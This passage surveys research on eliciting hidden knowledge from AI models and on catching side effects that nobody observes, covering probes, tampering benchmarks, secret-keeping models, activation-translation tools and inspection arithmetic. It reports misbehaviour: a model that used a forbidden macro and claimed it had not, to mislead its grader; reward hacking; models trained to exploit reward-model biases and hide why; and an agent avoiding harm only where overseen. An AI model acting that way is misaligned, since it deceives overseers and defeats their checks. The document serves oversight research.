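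Someone who knew only the Fermat test could not use it to distinguish 561 from a prime. Similarly, a predictor might forecast the same reassuring video for a safe diamond and for a rigged camera without any calculation that separates the two. In a sense, nothing in the predictor would indicate which was the case, so it couldn't give an honest answer, and a researcher who studied its internal workings couldn't extract one either. Better tests for primes exist, and Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody can tell apart. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

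ARC has since moved further from the original question. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the change from the perspective of a visitor who had found it hard to picture concrete ELK experiments on current models. The newer work centres on the *matching sampling principle*, which ARC set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Roughly, the principle holds that an algorithm with a short explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

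ARC wants such estimates for failures that are too rare to find by testing. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials to find a case where all three hold. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million trials each, and multiply the results.

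The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports progress on a simple case. It presents a way to estimate the average output of a wide, randomly initialised network without running it, and the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. But a randomly initialised network hasn't learned anything, so it has no knowledge to elicit.

The 2025 plan also depends on the catastrophe detector. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that a model smarter than its detector could fool it, but the post concentrates on estimating how often the detector fires. If the detector can't recognise a ruined ceiling, even a precise estimate of how often it fires will leave out ruined ceilings. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to help with deceptive appearances of this sort. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher lists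 it as optional, says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner".

Christiano returned to lead ARC in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says its work depends on two assumptions: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second less likely than not, and he puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still expects explanations to help people judge an AI by the causes of what they observe, but for now the difficulty is finding explanations at all.

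### Where there is something to elicit

Even a complete solution to ELK, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu define it, would guarantee only that the model never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A model that doesn't know what happened can answer wrongly without violating that guarantee. Asking could therefore help evaluators find side effects that only they missed, but it might not help with those the model missed too.

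Evaluators could gain most from asking the AI about a side effect when the AI has observed it and they have not. The kitchen robot that chipped a plate registered the knock in its gripper, so a direct translator asked "Is every plate whole?" would answer no. A human simulator would answer yes, as the owner would after seeing a tidy cupboard. If the floor robot had a moisture sensor in the flat below, asking the robot about the ceiling there could help in the same way.

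When only the agent misses the effect, it can't tell the evaluator anything about the effect that the evaluator doesn't already know. But asking might still reveal why the feedback isn't working. In the building example, 40% of the rooms lie above a flat and the robot can't tell which. If asked "Is there a flat below this room?", an honest robot would give the same answer in every room, a 40% chance. The evaluator would learn that the robot can only average their objections, and that it needs a plan of the building more than further complaints.

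The vault example is a poor guide to side effects that neither the AI nor its evaluators observe. Tampering changes why a diamond appears on camera, so the predictor has to account for it to predict the video correctly. Seepage into the flat below doesn't change why the floor looks clean, so the predictor can forecast every frame without representing the ceiling there. A test for abnormal causes would find nothing wrong with the video, which is accurate but doesn't show the ceiling.

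### When a predictor has reason to represent seepage

Suppose a predictor learns from the floor robot's records, which contain only the cleaning method and the video. Representing seepage would not improve its predictions of these records, so training would not favor a predictor that represents it.

This changes if the leak later affects something in the records. Suppose the neighbour below complains after 90% of leaks and never otherwise, and the complaints go into the records. Fast cleaning causes a leak 20% of the time, so 18% of fast cleanings lead to a complaint. Learning that fast cleaning brings complaints would now make the predictor more accurate. But it could link the method directly to the complaint, without representing water or ceilings.

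A second trace makes it more useful for the predictor to represent the leak itself. Suppose a plumber also visits after 90% of leaks, whether or not the neighbour complains. A predictor that links each event separately to fast cleaning would put the chance of both at 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2%. The actual chance is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2%. To predict this correctly, the predictor needs an internal quantity that behaves like a common cause, so that a complaint raises its estimate of a plumber's visit from 18% to 90%. A reporter could then try to translate that quantity into "there was a leak".

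The answer would also depend on when the evaluator asked. If complaints are the only trace, an honest and well-informed reporter would give these estimates after a fast cleaning:

| When the evaluator asks | Chance that this cleaning caused a leak |
|---|---|
| Before a complaint could have arrived | 20% |
| After a complaint | 100% |
| After the time for complaints has passed without one | 2.4% |

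Evaluators don't need a reporter to tell them about an effect if they can read the complaint themselves. Elicitation is more useful when the records contain a trace of the effect that people can't interpret, such as a slight shortfall in the liquid the robot recovers, spread over thousands of sensor readings. A predictor that has to forecast those readings may learn to recognise a leak from them. In that case, only the evaluators miss the effect, as with the chipped plate.

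The trace must also fall within the period that the predictor has to forecast. If each record ends an hour after the cleaning, complaints that arrive a week later can't influence training. A predictor may even stop tracking something that no longer affects the record. If a thief makes the vault's camera show a false picture permanently, the predictor must represent the false picture, but the diamond's later movements don't affect the video. The predictor might then give an informative answer to "Does the camera show the real room?" but not to "Where is the diamond?"

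### Knowing a risk and knowing an event

These arguments apply to a predictor trained on one robot's records. A language model is also trained to predict chemistry textbooks, warning labels and complaints about ceilings, so it can learn to represent seepage from complaints about other buildings. It may know that this kind of solvent seeps through old floorboards about 20% of the time, even though it receives no sign of whether that happened this time.

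That is knowledge of a risk, not knowledge of whether the solvent seeped this time. Christiano, Cotra and Xu list several informal signs that a model knows a fact, which they offer as a guide rather than as necessary conditions. One is that the fact helps the model on the particular input, so that it does better than it would if the fact were false. A model that sees only the video does equally well whether or not the solvent seeped. By that standard it doesn't know whether the solvent seeped, however much it knows about solvents. If an evaluator insisted on a yes or no, the most accurate reply would be "no" after every fast cleaning. That reply would be right 80% of the time, but wrong every time a ceiling was ruined.

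To correct the penalty, though, the evaluator needs to know only the risk that the solvent will seep. The robot has to choose a method before anyone can know whether it will, so the choice depends on the average harm. An evaluator who learns that the risk is 20% can subtract the average harm of 6 from every fast cleaning. An evaluator who learned of each event would subtract 30 from one fast cleaning in five and nothing from the rest, which comes to the same average but is noisier. Over 100 fast cleanings, the average from the second method would have a standard error of 1.2, while a known risk adds no such error.

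Penalizing the risk can also remove the reward for hiding evidence. In the earlier example, the robot learned to wipe away the pale mark that seepage left on the skirting board. If the evaluator subtracts 6 from every fast cleaning, with or without a mark, the robot gains nothing by wiping the mark away, and slow cleaning scores highest.

The penalty has to reflect the risk of what the robot actually did. A penalty of 6 is too low if the robot switches to a stronger solvent, and the video doesn't show the switch. But the robot set the strength, so it could tell the evaluator if it answered honestly. Repairing a particular ceiling still requires knowing what happened to it, and nobody can know how often such events happen unless somebody has observed them somewhere.

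The difference between the two reporters matters less for a risk that experts have written about, because a reporter that imitates a well-informed chemist would also give 20%. An ordinary question might be enough to get that answer, but an evaluator who has never thought about the flat below may not ask about it, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider only questions that people already understand. The evaluator could ask more broadly what damage the video might fail to show. The answer would then depend on whether the model applies what it knows about solvents to this floor, and the agents that Gupta and colleagues tested often failed to trace the consequences of their actions.

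For some side effects, the model has no specific risk to report. The robot that mops with the altered polish has no evidence of the new ingredient, so it could honestly report only how often manufacturers change a recipe without changing the label, if anyone has measured that. An agent choosing among outside tools could report slightly more, because Shi and colleagues found undeclared side effects in about one tool in forty. But if the tools' descriptions give no further clue, an honest agent would have to report the same risk for a harmless PDF converter as for the one that uploads the user's file.

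## How well do methods for eliciting hidden knowledge work in tests?

A model might honestly report a leak that its sensors registered, or the 20% risk that its solvent will seep, but evaluators need a way to tell honest reports from falsely reassuring ones. To test a method for this, researchers need information that the model has but doesn't report, and they need to know the right answer themselves. Many therefore choose a fact and train a model to hide or misstate it.

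A test is most relevant to side effects if it also requires the method to work on cases harder than those used to develop it, and if the hidden fact is a consequence of something the model did.

### Looking for consistent answers

Most of these methods read a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score such as the probability that a statement is true. Researchers usually choose the weights to fit examples that people have labelled, so they can't train the probe directly on cases that people can't judge.

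*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs almost no labels. It presents each statement to the model twice, once marked as true and once marked as false, and the probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues had not planted any knowledge in the models, so the probe's accuracy was their evidence that the models knew the answers.

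However, nothing in the formula refers to truth. A probe for what a typical person would believe, which is a version of the human simulator from the ELK problem, could also give consistent, confident answers. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods tended to find the most prominent feature in the activations, whether or not it represented knowledge.

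The formula also can't distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong, so researchers need a few labelled examples to decide which direction means "true". This step alone can make a probe look accurate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Fabien Roger that some probes with random weights score well after it.

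### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues built a test in which the right answers were known. They trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. On addition questions with Bob in the prompt, for example, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it accepts 24 + 31 = 65 and rejects 55.

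The model's correct answers for Alice are evidence that it can work out the truth. To test whether it still does so for Bob, the researchers trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's questions. This probe did almost as well as one for Alice's questions, so the activations still encoded the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

An evaluator wouldn't have those labels, so the main test used probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The test measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between those two scores.

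| Probe | Trained on | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between average activations for true and false statements | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, including Bob's hard ones | 15% |

The last row shows that CCS performed much worse when it learned from questions nobody can label. This is discouraging because the ability to learn from such questions was its main attraction.

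The method with the best average closed 92% of the gap for judging whether a review was positive, but only 40% for science questions. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the wrong answer that the model was about to give. In Mistral 7B, the only model in which the researchers report testing varied wording, mixing different styles of prompt reduced the average share of the gap closed across all methods from 63% to 41%.

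Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which identifies unusual internal calculations instead of extracting the right answer. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how much each new case differed from that normal pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

Every wrong answer in this test came from a prompt that named Bob instead of Alice, so the detector could have succeeded partly by noticing the name. But it did clearly worse on three sets of questions where the model behaved similarly for both names, which suggests that the detector responded at least partly to the errors.

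These results are good evidence that a probe can generalize from easy, honest cases to harder, dishonest ones. But the hidden facts were things like sums and the locations of cities, not consequences of the model's own actions.

### Sensors that report a false success

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used tests closer to the problem of the diamond in the vault. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with several measurements so that they all falsely report success. In one of the paper's four datasets, the vault is a short computer program containing a list with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the program, and three checks then report the vault's shine, its hardness and a description of its contents.

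In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the functions behind the other two checks. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three checks still indicate that it is there. A language model learns to predict the checks' results. The test measures whether a method can use this model to distinguish real successes from fake ones.

The researchers provided reliable labels only for programs built from 29 simple kinds of action, which never produce a fake success. The harder programs used another 76 kinds, and no method received true labels for those programs. The test therefore requires methods to generalize from easy programs to hard ones.

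One method learns from failed tampering. If two checks report a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably interfered. A probe can learn what such cases have in common and then look for the same signs when all the checks agree. The other three sets of data had different kinds of measurement:

- In stories about an AI with a profit target, the AI sometimes deceives its auditors. The probe for signs of tampering did best but remained far from perfect, and some other methods gave fake successes higher scores than real ones.
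- In an artificial task about rewriting text, the same probe clearly beat the simple methods but fell well short of a model trained on the true labels.
- In a task about whether programs were correct, simple methods did better than the specialised ones, and none came close to training on the true labels.

Four methods outperformed the simple ones on the vault test, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the results obtained with true labels.

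Roger and colleagues showed that the vault model predicted the checks well and that training on the true labels made it good at spotting fakes. This proves that the answer could be worked out from the program, but not that the model had worked it out before anyone trained it to.

In the programming task, one faulty function is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It still passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A model can predict these passes by doubling 1 and 2, without representing that the function is wrong. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that predicting test results may not require working out whether the function is correct.

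The hidden facts in this study are consequences of actions that the tested model did not take. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering, and the model only predicted its results.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never says the word.
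- Another obeys an instruction hidden in the user's message in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing what the instruction was.
- The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers then checked that each model used its secret. For example, when asked for hints about a word of its choice, the first model should choose its secret word. On tests like this, the trained models scored about as well as the original models did when the prompt gave them the secret. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the secret affects what the model does.

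A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. The auditor did best with *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Prefilling and a variant that has the model write the user's next message both succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the hidden instruction or the user's gender. Neither method requires access to activations.

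Reading activations also helped, though less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one such method, the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. This gives a list of words that the model is close to producing partway through its calculations. The same readings from the original models, which had no secrets, gave almost no help, so the signal came from the planted knowledge.

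However, nearly every method failed when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. The model can refuse without using the word, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it.

An earlier draft of the study reported better results from reading the activations of the word-game model. That model had been trained on little besides the word game, which left unusually clear traces of the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, the advantage largely disappeared. Planted secrets can therefore make a method look better than it would on knowledge a model acquired in ordinary training. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on the word game in which both kinds of method found the secret word.

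*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a newer method on 21 versions of the word-game model. The method groups similar activations, looks for groups that appear only after the secret training, and lists the words closest to each. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four closest words for at least one group, and in 12 it came first. But the activations came from games in which the model was giving hints, so the secret was relevant throughout.

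These experiments don't have a clear equivalent of easy and hard cases, although the auditor was always weaker than the model it questioned. The secrets came from training or the prompt, and none was a consequence of the model's actions.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what someone trained it to detect. Tools that translate activations into ordinary text could in principle reveal something that no evaluator had thought to ask about.

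Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training improves both copies together by minimising the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction h′:

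loss = average of ‖h − h′‖².

A description scores well if it helps the second copy, so nobody has to label what the activation means. The trained tools accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The scoring formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable mainly by first training the tools to produce summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two cases that involve a model's own conduct. In one, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure instead of the tool's. The translations referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy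 but not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an answer, supported the explanation that the model used its own earlier calculation.

In the other case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against its instructions and added a line to its work stating that it had used none. The text translated from its activations described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

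An evaluator who read the full record carefully could have found both the rigged result and the forbidden macro without the tool. The tool added a possible explanation of the behaviour, but there is no known correct account of what the model was thinking to check it against.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game in which the researchers knew the correct answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about 52 supposed biases in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind these habits. For auditors without access to the model's training data, the tool raised the success rate from less than 3% to 12–15%, so most attempts still failed.

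The tool's descriptions also include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. They could check this only for claims about what the model had read, and claims about its reasoning are harder to verify.

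The tool may also be guessing from context. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites research in which existing tests of such tools could be solved from the conversation alone, and the tools' output often reflected their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to check for this, using hidden facts such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. The researchers ask the model for the fact directly, in 32 wordings, once with the original text and once with the tool's descriptions of a few activations. If the model does better with the descriptions, the tool has revealed information that direct questions about the text did not.

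Under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reading activations can work better than reading the conversation only when the activations contain information the conversation doesn't, such as knowledge from training. That knowledge could include the general risk of seepage, but not a specific leak that nobody observed.

### Use in monitoring

In May 2026, Anthropic thought its translation tool required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because the tool generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation. By December, the company was running monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

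Demand for methods of eliciting hidden knowledge is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Probes take less compute to run than translation tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, which is scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. The company, which develops tools for studying the inside of AI models, built probes that detect this signal while a model is working.

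Here the hidden fact is the model's own behaviour, as with the forbidden macro. A model has to carry out the cheating itself, so it is likely to represent at least part of what it is doing. This reasoning doesn't apply to distant consequences, such as damage to the ceiling below.

### What a null result shows

These experiments all begin with a fact that the model holds, or could at least work out from its input, and none tests a side effect that the model had not represented. Their results are therefore relevant to the kitchen robot that registered a knock when it chipped a plate, but not to the floor robot that has no sensor in the flat below.

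Suppose researchers trained a probe to detect seepage from the floor robot's activations. The robot's inputs during a fast cleaning are the same whether or not the solvent seeps, so even an ideal probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on fast cleanings alone. But the researchers might test the probe on 100 fast cleanings, 20 of which caused seepage, and 100 slow ones, none of which did. A probe that detected only the cleaning method would rank each case of seepage above all 100 slow cleanings and level with the 80 harmless fast ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be (100 + 40) / 180 = 0.78, almost the same as the best probe's score on the quirky models, even though it couldn't tell which fast cleanings had ruined a ceiling. To test whether a probe can do that, the researchers would have to compare fast cleanings only with each other.

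A null result, where the probe does no better than chance, is also open to several explanations. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly don't, and sometimes the right explanation will be that the model has no hidden knowledge. But the method may also have missed it:

- The knowledge may be in another layer. In the auditing game, a translation tool trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while tools trained two-thirds of the way through did not.
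- The model may not have been using the knowledge at that moment, as when the word-game model refused a direct request.
- The activations may encode the knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.
- The reader may itself have a gap. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and how further training can leave them with blind spots for particular concepts.

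A null result is therefore stronger evidence if the method was likely to find the knowledge had it been there. Suppose researchers think there is an even chance that a model represents leaks, and their test detects such a representation 75% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. After a null result, the chance that the model represents leaks falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95) = 21%. If the test detects the representation only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 46%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting knowledge of leaks in a similar model, but planted knowledge can be unusually easy to find, as the first draft of the secret-keeping study showed.

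Even a convincing null result is evidence only about what the model represents, and doesn't show that the ceilings are intact.

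## What else limits harm from effects that nobody observes?

To find out whether the ceilings are intact, someone has to look at them. An inspector who visits the flat below gets an observation that neither the floor robot nor its evaluator had, so inspection can reveal an effect that both of them miss. If the effect follows a share p of the agent's actions and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one case is

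1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the effect occurs | Chance that ten inspections find it | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

Ten inspections would probably reveal the 20% risk of seepage but miss a 1% risk. It would take about 300 inspections to detect a 1% risk as reliably as 14 would detect the seepage risk.

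It takes longer to show that a method is safe. Fast cleaning is worth choosing only if the risk of seepage is below 1 in 15, and an evaluator would need 44 inspections in a row without damage to rule out a higher risk at the usual 95% level. The test can also do harm. If the true risk is 20%, ten fast cleanings ruin two ceilings on average and are worth 40 in total, compared with 80 for ten slow ones. The test then loses 40 in value, on top of the inspectors' time. Testing the solvent above an empty flat would reduce this loss.

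The arithmetic holds only if inspectors recognise the damage. If they overlook half the leaks, ten inspections have only a 65% chance of finding one. If stains take a week to appear, inspectors who arrive after an hour will find nothing, however many flats they visit. The agent must also behave the same way when nobody will inspect. The agent in Cloud and colleagues' grid experiment did not, because it avoided ghosts only on squares under oversight.

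### A few good labels or many cheap ones

Inspections cost more than judgements of a video, so developers must divide their budget between them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this tradeoff using ordinary language questions with two answer choices. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a weak label from a small language model at 10 cents. They trained a larger model on the weak labels first and then on the accurate ones.

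| Budget | Share of labels that were weak in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, because the model learned too little from a handful of accurate ones. Buying only accurate labels worked best on a large budget, and a mixture did better than either kind alone on budgets in between.

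The weak labels helped because they were right more often than chance. Labels based on the floor robot's video would be no better than chance about seepage, but the robot could still learn from them what a clean floor looks like. So a developer could use the cheap video labels for the cleaning and save the inspections for the ceiling.

Mallen and Belrose also tried using the accurate labels on the questions where the model was least certain. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Choosing inspections this way could be risky, however, because a reward model that confidently rates fast cleaning as harmless would never select it for inspection. Some inspections should therefore remain random. Methods for eliciting hidden knowledge could help choose the others, even if these methods are too unreliable to replace an inspector.

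### Feedback after the outcome

Evaluators can also wait for the consequences before they judge. *RLHS* describes training in which a language model simulates the consequences, so nobody has to wait for them or suffer them. In its main test, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a shopping assistant about three products whose features only the assistant knows. The customer then decides what to buy and rates the service. In standard RLHF, the customer rates the service right after deciding. With hindsight, a customer who bought something learns whether it meets their requirement before rating the service.

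The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways. Each person scored −1 for buying something unsuitable and 0 for buying nothing. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
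| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

This works even if the simulation is imperfect. An assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution can raise the customer's hopes, but it gains nothing because the promise doesn't change the simulated television's resolution. The simulation may still contain errors, but the assistant can't increase them by what it tells the customer.

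In this experiment, the assistant and the simulator both had the facts that the customer lacked. With the floor robot, the simulator helps only if it includes seepage. The evaluator then sees a ruined ceiling after one fast cleaning in five and learns to mark the method down. Without seepage, the evaluator sees an intact ceiling every time and becomes more confident in the wrong judgement. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem, but it slows training and people live with the damage in the meantime. It also requires the evaluator to hear about the outcome, which won't happen if the damage is in a stranger's flat or a distant stream.

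### Reports from the people affected

The neighbour downstairs can see a problem with the ceiling without an inspector and complain about it. A complaint takes almost no effort from the evaluator and can reveal an effect that nobody thought to look for. It also comes from an independent source, and Everitt and colleagues showed that such sources can correct corrupted feedback.

Saisubramanian and colleagues expect many side effects to be discovered only after deployment, when users see what an agent does in their own surroundings. But their methods are for effects that people experience immediately after the action that caused them. A stain that appears in a neighbour's home a week later is harder to connect to the robot, and the neighbour may not know that the robot exists.

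Complaints also understate how often an effect occurs. Suppose the solvent seeps through after 20% of fast cleanings but neighbours report only a third of the leaks. An evaluator who counts only the reported leaks would put the risk at 1 in 15, the level at which the two methods look equally good. If neighbours reported any fewer, the evaluator would favour fast cleaning. A few random inspections can correct for this. If inspectors find 20 leaks and neighbours had reported only 5 of them, the evaluator should assume about four leaks for every complaint.

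Relying on reports means that someone suffers the damage before the agent changes. If each complaint lowers the agent's reward, the agent can gain by making complaints less likely, for example by causing damage that people can't trace. Some victims can't report anything, such as the fish killed by the altered floor polish. Someone would have to find the dead fish and suspect the drain.

### Assuming the worst about rewards that nobody observes

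An agent can still act cautiously when nobody can observe an effect. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that sometimes receive no reward signal. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. The *monitored* version, which Parisi and others introduced in 2024, adds a monitor that controls whether the agent receives the true reward after each action or the symbol ⊥, which means that there is no reading. The agent still aims to maximise the true reward when it gets no reading, as when a supervisor leaves the room and stops giving scores.

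Sometimes the agent can obtain the missing readings. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it loses some reward for as long as monitoring stays on. The agent should press the button while it is learning where the reward is. Once it knows, it does best to leave monitoring off and collect the reward without seeing it.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classifies problems by what the agent could ever learn. A problem is *solvable* if some policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The extreme case is a *hopeless* problem, where every policy is best under some reward function that fits, which happens when the agent can never observe any reward.

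For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume that every reward it can never observe is as low as possible, and then find the best policy under that assumption. In their simplest example, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent assumes the unseen thing is a snake, so it moves up to the gold.

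The agent doesn't know at the start which rewards are unobservable, so in some episodes it tries actions whose rewards it has never seen, in case a reading appears. In the others, it follows the best policy under the worst-case assumption. With high probability, the agent provably comes close to the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. A monitor that works one time in twenty can therefore make learning about twenty times slower than one that always works.

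They tested this in a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some other squares were also worth −10, but the agent never observed the reward there. It learned to reach the treasure while avoiding those squares, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. An earlier algorithm kept visiting them. But the hidden squares in this test were as bad as the agent assumed. When the treasure chest is on a hidden square, the same caution stops the agent from ever collecting it.

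The approach would need changes to help the floor robot. An agent receives the symbol ⊥ when a reward is missing, and Kazemipour and colleagues assume that any number it receives is correct. The floor robot's evaluator gives every fast cleaning a score of 8.5, so the robot has no sign that part of the reward is missing. Developers would have to score the cleaning and the ceiling separately, and mark the ceiling's score as missing. They could do this without anyone seeing the ceiling, but they would have to think of it first.

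If they do, the robot assumes the worst about fast cleaning, which gives 10 − 30 = −20. But if nobody has ever checked the ceiling after a slow cleaning either, the worst case for slow cleaning is 8 − 30 = −22, so the robot cleans fast. Pessimism makes the robot choose slow cleaning only if someone has established that slow cleaning is harmless. Even then, if the solvent never seeped through, the robot would give up 2 in every room without preventing any damage. The episodes that search for missing readings could also cause harm, because the robot would have to keep cleaning fast, and perhaps ruining ceilings, to learn that no reading ever comes.

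### Asking before changing something

An agent can be cautious about changing particular features of its surroundings instead of about rewards. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe an agent that sorts these features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It doesn't change the ones it is unsure about unless the user says it may.

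In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes require the robot to open a door, and some also require it to move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot first works out which uncertain features could affect its choice. It can ignore one box and one door because no route it would choose changes them.

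The user then answers a single question about a limited number of features. For each possible question, the robot considers every combination of features that the user might allow it to change, and calculates how much worse its route could be than if it had asked the best alternative question. It asks the question with the smallest worst-case shortfall. This favours questions whose answers would be useful. Asking only about a box would be pointless, for instance, because the robot can't use the route past the box unless it may also open the door.

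The 2018 method assumes that the robot starts out knowing a safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same group, drops that assumption. Its robot tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible on average.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a complete model of what its actions do. It knows that crossing the carpet will make the carpet dirty and is unsure only whether the user minds. If the floor robot's model included the chance of seepage, the robot would refuse to clean fast until someone gave permission, so the method would protect the ceiling even though nobody could see it. The robot wouldn't ask about the ceiling if its model left the ceiling out. The user's answer must also be well informed, since someone who doesn't know what solvent does to plaster might give permission.

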